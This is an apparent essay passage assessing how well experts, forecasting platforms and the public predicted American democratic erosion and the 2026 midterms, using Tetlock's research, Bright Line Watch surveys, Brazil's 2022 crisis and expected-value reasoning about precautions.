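Tetlock's early study is still the best evidence on commentators as a group, because the experts gave probabilities and did not choose the questions. Some 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists made about 28,000 predictions. On average, they were only slightly more accurate than random guessing and slightly less accurate than a rule that predicted more of the same (summarised in Gardner and Tetlock 2011, *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*).

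A review of *Superforecasting*, Tetlock and Gardner's 2015 book, gives a much larger count, 82,361 predictions. Both numbers are probably right, because each question usually had three possible outcomes, and a third of 82,361 is about 27,500. The review also reports that about 15% of the events that experts gave little or no chance did happen, and about 27% of the events they considered certain did not.

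Those errors worsen a commentator's Brier score, on which lower is better. Saying 0% for events that happen 15% of the time gives an average score of 0.15, against 0.13 for saying 15%. Saying 100% for events that happen 73% of the time gives 0.27, against 0.20 for saying 73%.

Bright Line Watch's experts were right more often than Tetlock's when they called an event very unlikely, but 39% of the events they considered nearly certain did not happen. The comparison is rough because Tetlock asked about topics ranging from inflation to war, while Little scored only predictions about harmful political events.

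Tetlock's better forecasters differed from the worse ones in how they thought. He called the better ones foxes and the worse ones hedgehogs, after an old saying that the fox knows many things and the hedgehog one big thing. Hedgehogs applied a single idea to many subjects, were more likely to call something certain or impossible, and said "moreover" more often than "however". Foxes took information from many sources and were willing to say "maybe". Ideology and qualifications made little difference to accuracy. The foxes beat random guessing and occasionally the rule of predicting more of the same, though not by much.

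The World Bank's *(Not) predicting the future* quotes the critic Louis Menand, who summarized the study as finding that experts became less accurate as their confidence and fame increased. Television producers probably prefer guests who say democracy is finished or perfectly safe to guests who are unsure, so viewers may hear more from the less accurate experts.

Tetlock has since complained that reviewers made the experts sound worse than they were. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues point out that the study showed specialists struggling to beat outsiders to their field, and to beat base rates on matters such as changes of leader. It did not show that experts were only as accurate as dart-throwing chimps.

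The same paper scores forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that reached up to 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes in national borders. The researchers had expected specialists to lose some of their advantage by raising false alarms, since experts' careers benefit when their subject seems important. Scholars of authoritarianism have the same incentive. Tetlock and colleagues limited the study to slow changes with a 5–25% chance of happening over 25 years. The breakdown of a top-rated democracy falls within that range, with about a 7% chance at Klimm's rate. Researchers could run a similar study on democratic breakdown, but the results wouldn't be known until the 2050s.

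### Was the decline predictable?

Critics have blamed political scientists for failing to foresee democracy's recent troubles, as they blamed economists for missing the 2008 financial crisis. In *Democracy's Troubles Should Be No Surprise*, the Barnard political scientist Sheri Berman (2026) partly agrees, arguing that the troubles were predictable but that few people predicted them.

Berman argues that new democracies were likely to lose many of the gains made at the end of the twentieth century. Many gains were also lost after the bursts of democratisation in 1848 and after both world wars, which Berman attributes to toppling a dictator being easier than building courts and habits that last.

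For old and rich democracies, Berman draws on scholars such as Seymour Martin Lipset, who asked why German democracy had collapsed in one of the world's most advanced economies. They thought wealth protected democracy because it usually came with conditions such as a broad middle class, social mobility and divisions that cut across each other, so that political opponents might share a church or a region. Inequality has since grown in the United States, mobility has declined, and party loyalty increasingly lines up with education and geography. On this view, wealth no longer protects American democracy as well as it once did.

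We can test the theory for hindsight bias by applying it to earlier dates. It does well for 1975, when American inequality was low by later standards and both parties contained liberals and conservatives. Someone who shared Berman's view then would have been right to doubt that American democracy was in mortal danger.

The wave pattern is a worse guide to timing. Huntington dates the start of the second wave of democratisation to 1943 and its reversal to about 1958. The third wave began in 1974, so the same 15-year lag would have put its reversal in 1989, the year the Berlin Wall fell. By Berman's own figures, the democratic share of the world's countries rose from about 28% in 1987 to more than 60% in 2005. A prediction that the reversal would begin in 1989 would therefore have looked wrong for well over a decade.

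The United States raises a similar difficulty, because its inequality has been growing since about 1980. After the Arab uprisings of 2011, James Clapper, the US director of national intelligence, defended his analysts by saying that the causes of unrest had been visible for years but nobody could know what would set it off. Gardner and Tetlock call this an understatement. A cause that lasts for decades can justify a slightly higher risk estimate for every year, but forecasters can't use it to work out which year is the riskiest.

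It is also hard to say what evidence would have counted against Berman's theory. Hungary's democracy eroded much further than Britain's, although Hungary had less income inequality throughout the 2010s. The theory can explain this by Hungary being a new democracy, while it attributes decline in the United States, an old democracy, to inequality and polarisation. Together, these two explanations could fit almost any country that declined. The one scholar Berman credits with good warning, Thomas Carothers in 2002, was writing about countries emerging from dictatorship. Berman names no one who gave a similar warning about the United States.

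Berman's criticism is more justified when it is aimed at people who treated the risk as zero, as Przeworski did with "practically zero", because the record of rich democracies is compatible with a risk of 0.3% a year. A scholar who had read Lipset in 2005 would have had good reason to prefer an estimate of 0.3% to zero, but would still have expected American democracy to survive.

Lieberman and Mettler write that the attack of 6 January was "not a surprise" under their framework, which looks for four threats: polarisation, conflict over who belongs in the political community, rising inequality and growing executive power. They published the framework in 2020, before the attack, so they deserve more credit than people who explained it afterwards. But only one of the six periods of American history in their table, the present, has all four threats, and one case is too few to estimate how often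 the combination leads to an attempt to overturn an election.

Faulty memory makes commentators' records harder to judge. Menand, in *Everybody's an Expert*, reports Tetlock's finding that experts often misremembered the odds they had given once they knew the outcome. Readers can also be generous about an author's past predictions. On the night Orbán lost, Pearce (2026), in *The end of history comes for Viktor Orbán*, praised Francis Fukuyama for foreseeing in 1992 that right-wing nationalism would be liberal democracy's most dangerous challenger. But Berman uses Fukuyama's "end of history" to represent that era's optimism, and Fukuyama told *The Washington Post* in 2017 that 25 years earlier he had no theory of how democracies could go backward.

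## Pessimism and partisan bias among experts and the public

Bright Line Watch's experts were too pessimistic on average. They gave harmful events a 45% chance, and 22% of those events happened. This gap is called "pessimism bias", but at least four different faults could have produced it. Most of the commentators who got things wrong were also too pessimistic.

### Four errors that look alike

| Error | What the forecasts would look like | What would reveal it |
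|---|---|---|
| General pessimism | Too high for harmful events and too low for welcome ones, whoever holds power | Forecasts of good events as well as bad ones |
| Partisan bias | Too high for harm by one party, too low for harm by the other | The same questions about both parties |
| Frightening questions | Too high for any rare event, because unsure people answer near 50% | Forecasts of welcome events that rarely happen |
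| Overconfidence | Too extreme at both ends, so "almost impossible" events happen fairly often | Outcomes of events with very low forecasts |

The choice of questions can make a panel look pessimistic when it isn't. Suppose 82% of a panel know nothing about a set of bad events and answer 50%, while the other 18% know that such events happen 22% of the time. The panel's average is 0.82 × 50% + 0.18 × 22%, or about 45%, which matches the Bright Line Watch figure. Now suppose the questions were about rare good events, such as Congress limiting the president's pardon power. If these also happened 22% of the time, the same people would average 45% again and look too optimistic. On good events that usually happen, their average would be too low, and they would look pessimistic again.

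Nobody can run this test on the existing record because, as Little acknowledges, Bright Line Watch has asked about too few neutral or positive events.

Tetlock's experts made forecasts that were too extreme in both directions, but Bright Line Watch's experts were overconfident only about events they thought nearly certain. Overconfidence may explain some of the errors in Bright Line Watch's highest forecasts, but it can't explain why the forecasts were too high across the whole scale.

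### Why experts might be gloomy

People often judge how likely something is by how easily they can picture it, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Treisman (2024), in *Psychological Biases and Democratic Anxiety*, suggests that this makes coups, stolen elections and civil wars seem more probable than ordinary, messy politics. The paper cites *New York Times* columnist Michelle Goldberg, who had just read a book about how the United States might slide into civil war and found such stories "more imaginable" than ones in which the country turns out fine. News coverage can have the same effect. The number of *New York Times* articles containing "fake news" rose from three in 2013 to 1,611 in 2017, then fell to 224 in 2022.

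Treisman also describes a "warning-signs fallacy", in which people confuse how often a sign precedes a disaster with how often disaster follows the sign. Many throat cancer patients have a persistent cough, but most people with a persistent cough don't have throat cancer. As an invented political example, suppose that 90% of civil wars follow severe polarisation, and that in any year 30% of countries are severely polarised and a civil war starts in 1% of countries. The chance of civil war in a polarised country is then 0.9 × 1% / 30%, or 3%. That is three times the average risk, but somebody who remembers only the 90% will be far too worried.

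The third habit is negativity bias, the tendency to pay more attention to bad news than to good. Treisman found some biases that push the other way, such as a wish to believe that the existing system is sound, but thought they were probably weaker.

Treisman argues that people can easily picture gradual erosion because Erdoğan, Orbán and India's Narendra Modi are vivid figures to anyone who follows the news. He is answering the objection that erosion is dull, so people should find it hard to picture and underestimate it. In his account, when a politician at home berates journalists or promotes loyal judges, people think of Orbán and forget how many politicians do the same without ending democracy. That was a fair point in January 2024, but it looks weaker now that V-Dem has recorded a steep American decline, because some of the people who saw the parallel were partly right.

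Treisman offers these explanations as hypotheses, without evidence that the biases cause the alarm. The biases are also common to everyone, so they can't easily explain why some groups of experts did better than others.

Little gives a simpler explanation in a university interview quoted by Liberty Nation, a conservative opinion site. People who spend a lot of time on bad scenarios may overestimate how likely they are. Career choice would then produce the bias, because scholars who worry about democracy are the ones who study threats to it.

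The evidence for this is mixed. Scholars of comparative politics, many of whom study how democracies fail abroad, were more pessimistic than specialists in American politics, as Little's explanation would predict. But the experts who answered Bright Line Watch's surveys most often were less pessimistic than those who answered once or twice. In October 2022, about 11% of the panel posted on Twitter about American democracy at least weekly. *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion* reports that they rated it 66 on average, compared with 68 for Twitter users who didn't post regularly about it and 65 for experts who didn't use Twitter. The frequent posters expected lower ratings five and ten years ahead than the other Twitter users, but they were not clearly more pessimistic than the non-users.

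### Is the pessimism partisan?

Liberty Nation offers a political explanation, arguing that Bright Line Watch, Freedom House and V-Dem rely on left-leaning scholars. It cites Little's finding of pessimism in support, but Little didn't know which party any of the experts supported, so the finding is not evidence for this explanation.

Political scientists lean Democratic. Atkeson and Taylor (2019), in *Partisan Affiliation in Political Science*, looked up political science faculty in the public voter registration files of Florida and North Carolina. About 62% of those registered to vote were Democrats and 9% were Republicans, a ratio of almost seven to one. Among all registered voters in those states, 37–39% were Democrats and 30–35% were Republicans. *Nature and Consequences of Ideological Hegemony in American Political Science* puts the ratio across the profession at six to one or more.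 Langbert and Stevens (2021), in *Partisan registration of faculty in flagship colleges*, counted 8.5 Democrats for every Republican among 12,372 professors of all subjects at highly ranked colleges.

Heterodox Academy, which campaigns for a wider range of opinion in universities, cautions that the most rigorous studies find the smallest imbalances, and that such ratios leave out the many professors who are moderate or belong to neither party. Nearly 30% of the professors in Atkeson and Taylor's two states belonged to neither party, although the unaffiliated professors in North Carolina voted more often in Democratic primaries than in Republican ones.

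Bright Line Watch doesn't ask its experts which party they support, because it wants them to know that it values their expertise. If about 9% of them are Republicans, the July 2026 panel had around 50, enough for a rough comparison by party. There is indirect evidence, because Bright Line Watch asks both experts and the public to judge the United States on 30 democratic principles. The experts' answers have a steady correlation of about 0.80 with those of Democrats, but their correlation with Republicans' answers dropped sharply in late 2019 and again after the 2020 election. This could be because the experts share the Democrats' bias or because the Democrats have judged more accurately.

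Bright Line Watch's *America Confronts the State of Its Politics in 2024* (2024) comes closest to a fair test of forecasts, which can be checked against events. The survey asked the same experts several identical questions about Kamala Harris and Trump a few weeks before the presidential election, while Biden was still in office.

The experts gave Harris a 53% chance of winning and Trump 48%, close to the toss-up in published forecasts, so this forecast showed no sign of wishful thinking. Ordinary partisans were much less balanced, with 90% of Democrats expecting Harris to win and 87% of Republicans expecting Trump to. Those figures exaggerate the difference a little, because someone who gave Harris a 55% chance would also have named her as the winner.

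The experts also thought Trump was much more likely than Harris to declare victory before the Associated Press called the race (80% to 24%). Trump did so about three hours before the call, and Harris did not. About 75% of the experts expected Harris to concede if she lost, and she conceded the day after the election. Only 7% expected the same of Trump, but he won, so that forecast was not tested. The experts expected much worse conduct from Trump than from Harris, and none of these outcomes contradicted them.

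The experts thought Trump would probably attack the counting of late postal votes and encourage violence or intimidation, giving each at least an 80% chance. Neither happened. The experts were not asked the same questions about Harris, so it is impossible to tell whether they were too harsh on Trump or too pessimistic about candidates in general.

Some of their other forecasts are harder to attribute to party. They gave a 10% chance that a faithless elector, a member of the Electoral College who votes against their state's result, would decide the presidency. That had not happened in the previous 59 elections, so the 3/N rule used earlier for rich democracies gives an upper bound of about 5%. They gave a 12% chance that the House of Representatives would choose the president, which it had done after two of those elections. Partisan worry may have raised the 12%, since Republicans controlled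 more state delegations and the House would probably have chosen Trump. It is less likely to have affected the 10%, because a faithless elector could have helped either side. Both forecasts look like ordinary overestimates of strange and rare events.

One forecast made under Biden was too optimistic. Of the 40 harmful events with a median forecast below 50%, only the indictment of Biden's son Hunter happened. A Democratic-leaning panel might be expected to underestimate trouble on the Democratic side. But this is a single event, and an odd one to count as harmful, since a Justice Department that charges the president's son could be showing that the law applies to everyone.

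In its July 2026 survey, Bright Line Watch asked the experts to predict America's rating in 2032 under three possible winners of the 2028 election. The average prediction was 72 if a Democrat wins, 67 if a Republican without Trump's endorsement wins, and 49 if a Republican with his endorsement wins. The 18-point gap between the two Republicans is much larger than the five-point gap between the Democrat and the unendorsed Republican, so the experts' fear seems to be mostly about Trump and his chosen successors, with a much smaller preference for Democrats.

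That preference may also show in the tactics they approve of. The experts strongly supported statehood for Washington, D.C., and Puerto Rico when asked about hardball tactics that are legal but break with custom. Statehood for Washington would almost certainly give the Democrats two more senators. But the experts may think that people without a vote in Congress should have one, and they rejected tactics such as adding seats to the Supreme Court.

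A proper test would need forecasts about misconduct by both parties. Bright Line Watch could have collected some in its November 2024 survey, but none of the 14 future events it asked about was misconduct by a Democrat. On 1 December, days after the survey closed, Biden pardoned his son Hunter, having repeatedly said that he would not, and Bright Line Watch had not asked its experts how likely that was. Metaculus (2025) answered its index questions retrospectively for the Biden years, but it had no forecasts from those years to compare with the answers.

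If the bias is partisan, Little's correction could make forecasts less accurate under a Democratic president, because experts' forecasts of abuses might already be too low and the correction would lower them further.

### How the public's ratings change sides

Bright Line Watch does know the party preferences of the members of the public it surveys, and their answers show clear partisan bias. It noted in its early 2026 report that, since 2017, supporters of both parties have rated American democracy higher when their own party held the White House. In the autumn of 2024, Democrats gave it 64 and Republicans 54. By February–March 2026, with Trump in office, Democrats gave it 45 and Republicans 64, the widest gap on record. The gap had narrowed by July, when Democrats gave it 50 and Republicans 59.

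In the 2024 survey, respondents also predicted the rating for 2027 under each candidate. Here are the predictions for a Trump victory, with the latest ratings:

| Group | Rating in autumn 2024 | Expected in 2027 if Trump won | Rating in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 69 | 48 | 60 |
| Democrats | 64 | 32 | 50 |
| Republicans | 54 | 66 | 59 |
| Whole public | 57 | 48 | 52 |

Experts, Democrats and Republicans each correctly predicted whether their own ratings of democracy would rise or fall, but so far all three groups have overestimated the size of the change. General pessimism can't explain the Republicans' error, because they were too optimistic. Republicans also expected a rating of 36 under Harris, while Democrats expected 76, but neither forecast can be checked because Harris lost.

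The public as a whole has come closest, at four points too low, because the two parties' errors partly cancelled out. Errors don't cancel out this way on a panel with seven Democrats for every Republican.

Confidence in elections moves in a similar way. Bright Line Watch measured a jump of 31 points among Republicans within weeks of Trump's victory. The figures are for people who were very or somewhat confident that officials would count, or had counted, votes nationwide as voters intended:

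| Survey | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Before the 2024 election | 59% | 87% |
| After the 2024 election | 90% | 81% |
| February–March 2026 | 70% | 55% |
| July 2026 | 58% | 66% |

The last two rows are the most interesting because the presidency didn't change hands between them. Bright Line Watch suggests that the Democrats' growing chance of winning Congress partly explains the difference. Trump's claims of widespread fraud may also have worried Republicans, although their confidence didn't measurably change after his national address on 16 July. People may say they trust the count partly because they expect their party to win.

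Pew Research Center's *How confident are Americans in the midterm elections’ fairness and accuracy?* (2026) found almost no gap between the parties, with 55% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats confident that the elections would be fair and accurate. In April 2020, under Trump, 75% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats were confident, and in August 2022, under Biden, the figures were 46% and 81%. But the two parties worried about different things in 2026. 53% of Democrats were confident that every citizen who wanted to vote would be able to, compared with 83% of Republicans, while 37% of Republicans thought that American elections do well at keeping ineligible people from voting, compared with 79% of Democrats.

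After Trump lost in 2020, 27% of Republicans considered the result legitimate, while 83% of Democrats did after Harris lost in 2024. Bright Line Watch thinks the main reason for the difference is that Harris conceded at once, while Trump claimed that the Democrats had stolen the election. If so, the size of the public's partisan bias depends a lot on how the losing candidate responds.

People's memories of democracy have also shifted, especially among Democrats. In July 2026, Democrats rated American democracy in 2017 at 63, but they had rated it 56 at the time. They rated 2020 at 60, up from 52 at the time. Their rating of 2024 fell from 62 to 52, perhaps because Trump won again that year. Republicans' later ratings were closer to their original ones.

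Surveys that ask people to look back can overstate decline. Democrats' recollections imply a 13-point fall since 2017, from 63 to 50, but their answers at the time imply a fall of only six points.

### Predictions of civil war and cancelled elections

Most polls ask whether people are worried, and the answers can't be scored for accuracy. Science News' *Is U.S. democracy in decline?* (2024) cites a December 2023 poll in which more than 60% of Americans thought democracy was at risk depending on who won the next election, with each party seeing the other as the threat. Some polls name an event and a deadline. In June 2018, Rasmussen Reports asked likely voters whether the United States would have a second civil war within five years, and 31% thought it likely, including 37% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans. No civil war had begun by June 2023.

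In August 2022, 43% of Americans told YouGov that a civil war was at least somewhat likely within ten years. That period does not end until 2032, but Metaculus forecasters put the chance of a civil war before 2031 at about 3%. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because "somewhat likely" can mean a fairly low probability and YouGov did not define "civil war".

The public also overestimated how much the pandemic would interfere with the 2020 election. In April of that year, two-thirds of Americans, including 80% of Democrats, told Pew Research Center that the pandemic was likely to significantly disrupt people's ability to vote. Turnout that November was the highest in more than a century, partly because states had made it easier to vote by mail.

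Bright Line Watch's question about the current political system is the closest it has come to asking about cancelled elections. In July 2026, 14% of the public, including 16% of Democrats and 9% of Republicans, chose the description in which voters can't remove those in power. Only 1% of the experts chose it, so they were much less pessimistic than the public on the most extreme claim about American democracy. Less than four months after the July survey, voters took both houses of Congress away from the president's party.

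## Whether warnings prevent what they predict

People who had spent two years warning about the midterms could answer the charge of false alarm by saying that the election went well because others heeded their warnings. If so, some forecasts that now look too pessimistic helped prevent the problems they predicted, as the forecasters intended.

A warning is self-defeating when it leads officials, courts or voters to do something they would not otherwise have done, and their actions make the predicted event less likely. The prediction can then turn out wrong because the warning helped prevent the event.

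Suppose a president has a 40% chance of seizing ballots if nobody prepares and a 5% chance if the states do. A commentator forecasts 40%, the states prepare, and the president seizes nothing. The forecast has a squared error of 0.16, even though it correctly stated the risk without preparation. If the chance had been 2% all along, the same forecast would have had the same error. The chance of no seizure was 95% in the first case and 98% in the second, so the outcome barely helps distinguish them. Someone who initially found the two cases equally likely should now put the first at about 49% and the second at about 51%.

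Democracy's survival is therefore almost no help in telling whether a warning worked or was baseless, and the argument that warnings prevent breakdowns can excuse any false alarm. Nobody could disprove a claim by Willy Brandt's admirers that Western Europe stayed democratic because people heeded his gloomy forecast.

A warning can be checked if it names in advance who will act and how. For example, if a warning says "the president will stop the Postal Service carrying ballots unless the states get a court to block him", a reader can check whether the president gave the order, whether the states sued and whether a court ruled before the order took effect. If the order went ahead unopposed and the ballots still arrived, the warning was wrong. If the president never gave the order, the states' lawyers may have deterred him, but that would need separate evidence.

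Forecasters who could already see the preparations have less of an excuse for a wrong prediction. Those on Metaculus in August 2026 should have accounted for everything the states had announced by then.

### Forecasts for November 2026

Some of the gloomiest forecasts came from conservatives. In October 2025, three veteran election lawyers told a conference that the midterms would take place but probably not be free and fair, according to Above the Law's *election law experts calmly describe end of democracy* (2025). A month later, state and local officials from both parties were preparing for federal interference without knowing what form it might take. Steve Simon, Minnesota's secretary of state, compared the work to planning for natural disasters, Parks (2025) reported in *How could Trump interfere in the midterms?* By August 2026, staff on a Senate Democratic task force had listed about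 100 possible threats, including a national election emergency and troops at polling places, according to OPB's *How Democrats in Congress are preparing for Trump midterm election interference* (2026).

The forecasts in Rakich (2026) can be scored, at least roughly, unlike a list of 100 threats, which is a planning tool. For Votebeat, a news site that covers voting, Rakich asked 37 specialists in election administration how likely various scenarios were. They answered early in 2026, a few weeks after the FBI raided an election office in Fulton County, Georgia.

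| Scenario for the midterms | Experts who thought it at least somewhat likely | Result by 10 November |
|---|---|---|
| Federal government makes new voters prove citizenship | At most 3 of 37 | Did not happen |
| Federal forces deploy at or near polling places | 27 of 37 | Did not happen |
| Trump asks for the seizure of voting equipment during the election | Slight majority | No public sign |
| Trump asks for the seizure of voting equipment afterwards | More than three-quarters | No public sign |
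| Many losing candidates claim that fraud changed the result | Almost three-quarters | Did not happen |
| Someone succeeds in overturning a congressional or statewide result | At most 6 of 37 | Did not happen |

The specialists were right to be calm about the events in the top and bottom rows and seem to have been too worried about the other four. "Somewhat likely" is a loose phrase, and a private request to seize machines might not become public for years. Still, they expected the administration to try to use force and fail, and it didn't try. Christopher Mann of the Center for Election Innovation and Research predicted that election officials, courts and other local officials would stop any attempt to seize equipment, but that remains untested because nobody made the attempt.

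The Princeton political scientist Frances Lee published the opposite forecast in September and called it "falsifiable optimism". Lee predicted that the midterm would be normal, that redrawn districts would not protect the Republicans from a swing against them, and that "loser's consent" would largely hold. Loser's consent is the willingness of defeated candidates and their supporters to accept that the winner may govern.

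In July, Bright Line Watch had asked about a narrow version of this, whether two or more losing major-party candidates in competitive races for governor or senator would refuse to concede. The experts' forecast was 14% after the correction for pessimism. Metaculus forecasters gave 17%, and the AI forecasters Preseen, FutureSearch and Mantic gave 26%, 37% and 42%. All of them rated it extremely unlikely that anyone would use allegations of fraud or foreign interference to block certification, the step in which officials make results final.

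### What happened

The Democrats won about 57% of House seats and 55% of Senate seats, and turnout was around 49%, the highest in a midterm since the 1940s (Kenworthy 2026, *The 2026 US Midterms*). On election night Trump told *The New York Times* that he was "absolutely willing" to accept the results. By Saturday he was reposting comments that questioned them (Klas 2026, *Election interference didn't simply disappear on its own*).

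Election day passed without a federal confrontation. By the end of the night no major national or statewide Republican had disputed the results, according to Huseman (2026) in *Election officials prepared for the worst. Trump’s midterm threats never fully materialized*.

Lee's predictions came true, but some were easier to make than others. The president's party has lost seats in Congress in all but two midterms since 1938, and Sides and Lee note that the Republicans' losses were almost exactly what one would expect from history for a president with approval in the mid to upper 30s. Levitsky and Way also expected the opposition to win, so the result does little to settle their disagreement with Lee.

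The redistricting forecast was riskier. North Carolina's Republicans had redrawn their map to win 11 of the state's 14 House seats, but the Democrats looked set to win 10. By spreading their voters across more districts, the Republicans had left more of their seats exposed to a large swing.

Loser's consent was the hardest outcome to predict, since Trump had signalled that he might call a defeat rigged. Lee relied on an earlier Bright Line Watch study, which found that most losers in the contested congressional elections of 2020 and 2022 had conceded. The refusals came mainly from first-time candidates who had lost badly. The pattern seems to have continued in 2026. VanderHart (2026) reports in *‘I’m back to work’* that Christine Drazan, the Republican who lost the race for governor of Oregon, conceded three days after the vote.

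*The New York Times* was less impressed, and suggested on 12 November that failing to concede might be more frequent than ever, in a passage that appears in Political Wire's *The Concession Call Is No Longer a Given* (2026). The passage was partly about manners, such as whether the loser telephones the winner, and a candidate who skips the call has not necessarily claimed victory. But Alaska's Senate race and several House races were still too close to call that day, and Lee had said that very close races would be the tougher test. In Mississippi, where a Democratic win looked likely, the Republican state chairman promised that there was no election denial going on.

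If Metaculus resolves the question about refusals as No at the end of December, the squared errors will be 0.02 for the experts' adjusted forecasts, 0.03 for the Metaculus forecasters and 0.07 to 0.18 for the AI forecasters. This would be another small success for Little's correction, though on only one question.

The lawyers who expected the election not to be free and fair are harder to score. Bauer (2026), in *Why the Trump Election Interference Strategy Failed*, called it free and fair. Grossman (2026), in *Massive Midterm Rebuke, Still More Democratic Backsliding*, thought Trump's abuses of power had made it less than fully free and fair, although the voters prevailed.

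### Why the feared interference did not come

The danger may have been smaller than people thought. Grossman had argued in January that Trump would not go all out to steal the midterms because, unlike in 2020, he was not personally at risk. Trump gave this some support after the defeat by insisting that he hadn't been on the ballot. In ECPS's *Prof. Frances E. Lee* (2026), Lee is optimistic for a different reason, distinguishing what the administration wanted to do from what it could do. American states run their own elections, under judges whom the president can't dismiss, so there is no single office for a president to capture.

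The administration's Justice Department did, however, sue 30 states for access to confidential voter records and threaten election officials with prosecution. Trump also tried to make the Postal Service refuse to carry official election mail, which is close to what the imaginary warning about ballots described, but the Supreme Court blocked him. By mid-October, at least 34 federal district court decisions had halted or blocked the administration's efforts. Judges appointed by Republican presidents issued 12 of those decisions, including eight by Trump appointees.

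The evidence for prevention is strong in these cases, because somebody opposed an order or a lawsuit and a court stopped it. The evidence that predictions caused the opposition is weaker. States would have defended themselves against lawsuits whether or not any commentator had foreseen them. Maine's secretary of state, Shenna Bellows, traced the states' joint planning to what the administration had already done: the first of those lawsuits, Trump's calls to take control of elections and the presence of immigration agents in Minnesota and Maine, according to Democracy Docket's *State election chiefs are huddling to plan responses to Trump's expected interference*.

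Local officials prepared too. In a Brennan Center survey (2026), 71% had planned for at least one of several scenarios that could disrupt an election, and 80% intended to coordinate with law enforcement. Some of this preparation is routine, since election offices plan for emergencies before every election.

No one knows whether any of it kept federal agents away from polling places. Huseman found that election officials could not tell whether their preparations had deterred intervention. Bauer, a former White House counsel, suggests several other reasons why Trump never used emergency powers. The public had reacted badly to immigration sweeps in Minnesota, private polling may have shown that the risks exceeded the rewards, and lawyers may have told him he would lose in court again. Bauer admits that this is speculation and expects any answer to come from documents and witnesses.

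Others credit the size of the defeat. Jonathan Diaz of the Campaign Legal Center, which had challenged federal interference in court, told Klas that the voters "put the final nail in the coffin" because overturning a result is much harder after a heavy loss. His view deserves extra weight because a lawyer who had spent months on these cases had good reason to credit the lawyers instead.

But the margin can explain only what happened after the count, because nobody knew it while people were voting. A party that expects to lose heavily also has more reason to interfere early. Alaska also fits this explanation poorly. The race there was close, and Kenworthy lists it among the elections whose results the administration had tried to get thrown out. With the Senate already lost, however, the administration had much less to gain from fighting over one seat.

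The most likely explanation is that courts stopped the changes to voting rules and the wide margin removed most of the reason to dispute the count. It is still unclear whether election day itself was quiet because the danger had been overstated or because deterrence worked, and both explanations fit about equally well. A close presidential election in 2028 would be a better test. The losers should accept that result too if the danger was overstated, but they may not if the margin was what mattered in 2026.

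### Brazil, 2022 to 2023

In Brazil, the margin was tiny, and witnesses have since described what happened in private. President Jair Bolsonaro claimed for much of his term, without evidence, that the country's electronic voting machines were open to fraud. Many people warned that he would not accept defeat, and some of them acted. The electoral court defended the machines in public, American officials told Brazil's government and armed forces to respect the vote, and foreign governments were ready to recognise the winner at once.

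Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva won the run-off on 30 October 2022 with 50.9% of the vote. Leading politicians, including some of Bolsonaro's allies, accepted the result that night, as did the United States. Bolsonaro never plainly conceded. The former commanders of the army and air force later testified that he had discussed a decree with them that would have kept Lula from taking office, and that they had refused to support it. In September 2025 Brazil's Supreme Court convicted Bolsonaro of attempting a coup and sentenced him to more than 27 years in prison.

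So the danger was real, and a large margin can't explain why the plan failed. It failed largely because the commanders refused. How much the warnings contributed to their refusal is less clear. Foreign pressure and quick recognition probably made a coup look less likely to succeed, but the commanders may have refused for other reasons.

On 8 January 2023, a week after Lula's inauguration, thousands of Bolsonaro's supporters stormed Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential palace. Brazil's intelligence agency had warned officials about the gathering in the days before, but the police sent far too few officers.

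### When a small risk justifies a precaution

Political Wire's *A Big Win for Democracy* (2026) quotes a post in which the political scientist Jonathan Bernstein concluded after the midterms that the "doomers" had been mistaken, while the "alarmists" had done well to point out real threats. A doomer predicts that the election will fail, and an alarmist says that it might unless somebody acts. The distinction is useful if people apply it before the election, because after a quiet one every doomer has a reason to claim to have been an alarmist.

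A warning can justify a precaution even when the predicted harm is unlikely. The precaution is worth taking when the probability of the harm, multiplied by the loss it would cause, exceeds the cost of the precaution. In an invented example, a state puts the chance of a federal raid on its voting equipment at 5% and the loss at $20 million, mostly for rerunning elections. The expected loss is 0.05 × $20 million, or $1 million, so spare machines and lawyers on call look worth paying for at $400,000.

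This assumes that the precaution removes the whole risk. If it removes only half, it saves $500,000 on average, which is still more than it costs. In general, a precaution that costs C and removes a fraction f of the risk of a loss L is worth taking if the probability p satisfies

p > C / (f × L)

Here the threshold is $400,000 / (0.5 × $20 million), or 4%. An official who believes the 5% forecast should therefore buy the machines, even though there is a 95% chance they won't be needed. If the raid doesn't come, the forecast and the purchase were both still reasonable. Steve Simon could therefore have been right to prepare for a disaster even if Lee was right that the midterms would be normal.

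Exaggerated forecasts do little harm when precautions are cheap. The Bright Line Watch experts' average forecast of 45% and the actual rate of 22% are both far above the 4% threshold, so either would justify the precaution. But if the precaution cost $3 million, the threshold would be 30%. A state that relied on the experts' forecast would buy it and lose money on average, because the actual rate was below 30%.

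If the possible loss is large enough, almost any precaution seems to pass the test. Someone who values American democracy at trillions of dollars could justify very expensive measures against a one-in-a-million risk. So the test also has to include the damage that the precaution might do to democracy. Shortly before the 2022 run-off, Brazil's electoral court gave itself the power to order online platforms to remove false claims about the election within hours. Critics objected that this gave judges too much control over political speech.

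### The cost of false alarms

Even when precautions are cheap, warnings can do harm by frightening voters, which may suit whoever is making the threats. In *Voting Experts Feared “Chaos” on Election Day. So Far, It Hasn't Materialized* (Fifield and Elkind, 2026), experts said the administration aimed to raise anxiety about the midterms. In Rakich's survey, 16 of the 37 specialists thought threats or intimidation would probably keep a significant number of people from voting. The high turnout suggests fear did not keep many away, though nobody knows how many would have voted without it.

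Fear of an unlikely danger can also distract people from a likelier one. In January 2026 Trump floated the idea of cancelling the midterms, and White House officials later called the remark facetious. Votebeat (2026) argued that fear of a cancelled election distracted people from the real risk, which was that they would distrust the results.

Warnings can also lose credibility. Suppose each warning followed by nothing makes the state in the example a tenth less likely to act on the next one. After ten such warnings, the chance that it acts is 0.9^10, or about 35%. If the eleventh warning concerns a 30% risk, acting on it would be worth 0.3 × 0.5 × $20 million − $400,000, or $2.6 million on average. With only a 35% chance of acting, the state loses about $1.7 million of that on average. Ten warnings about 5% risks, each worth $100,000 on average if the state acts, would have gained it at most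 $1 million, so the state would have been better off without them.

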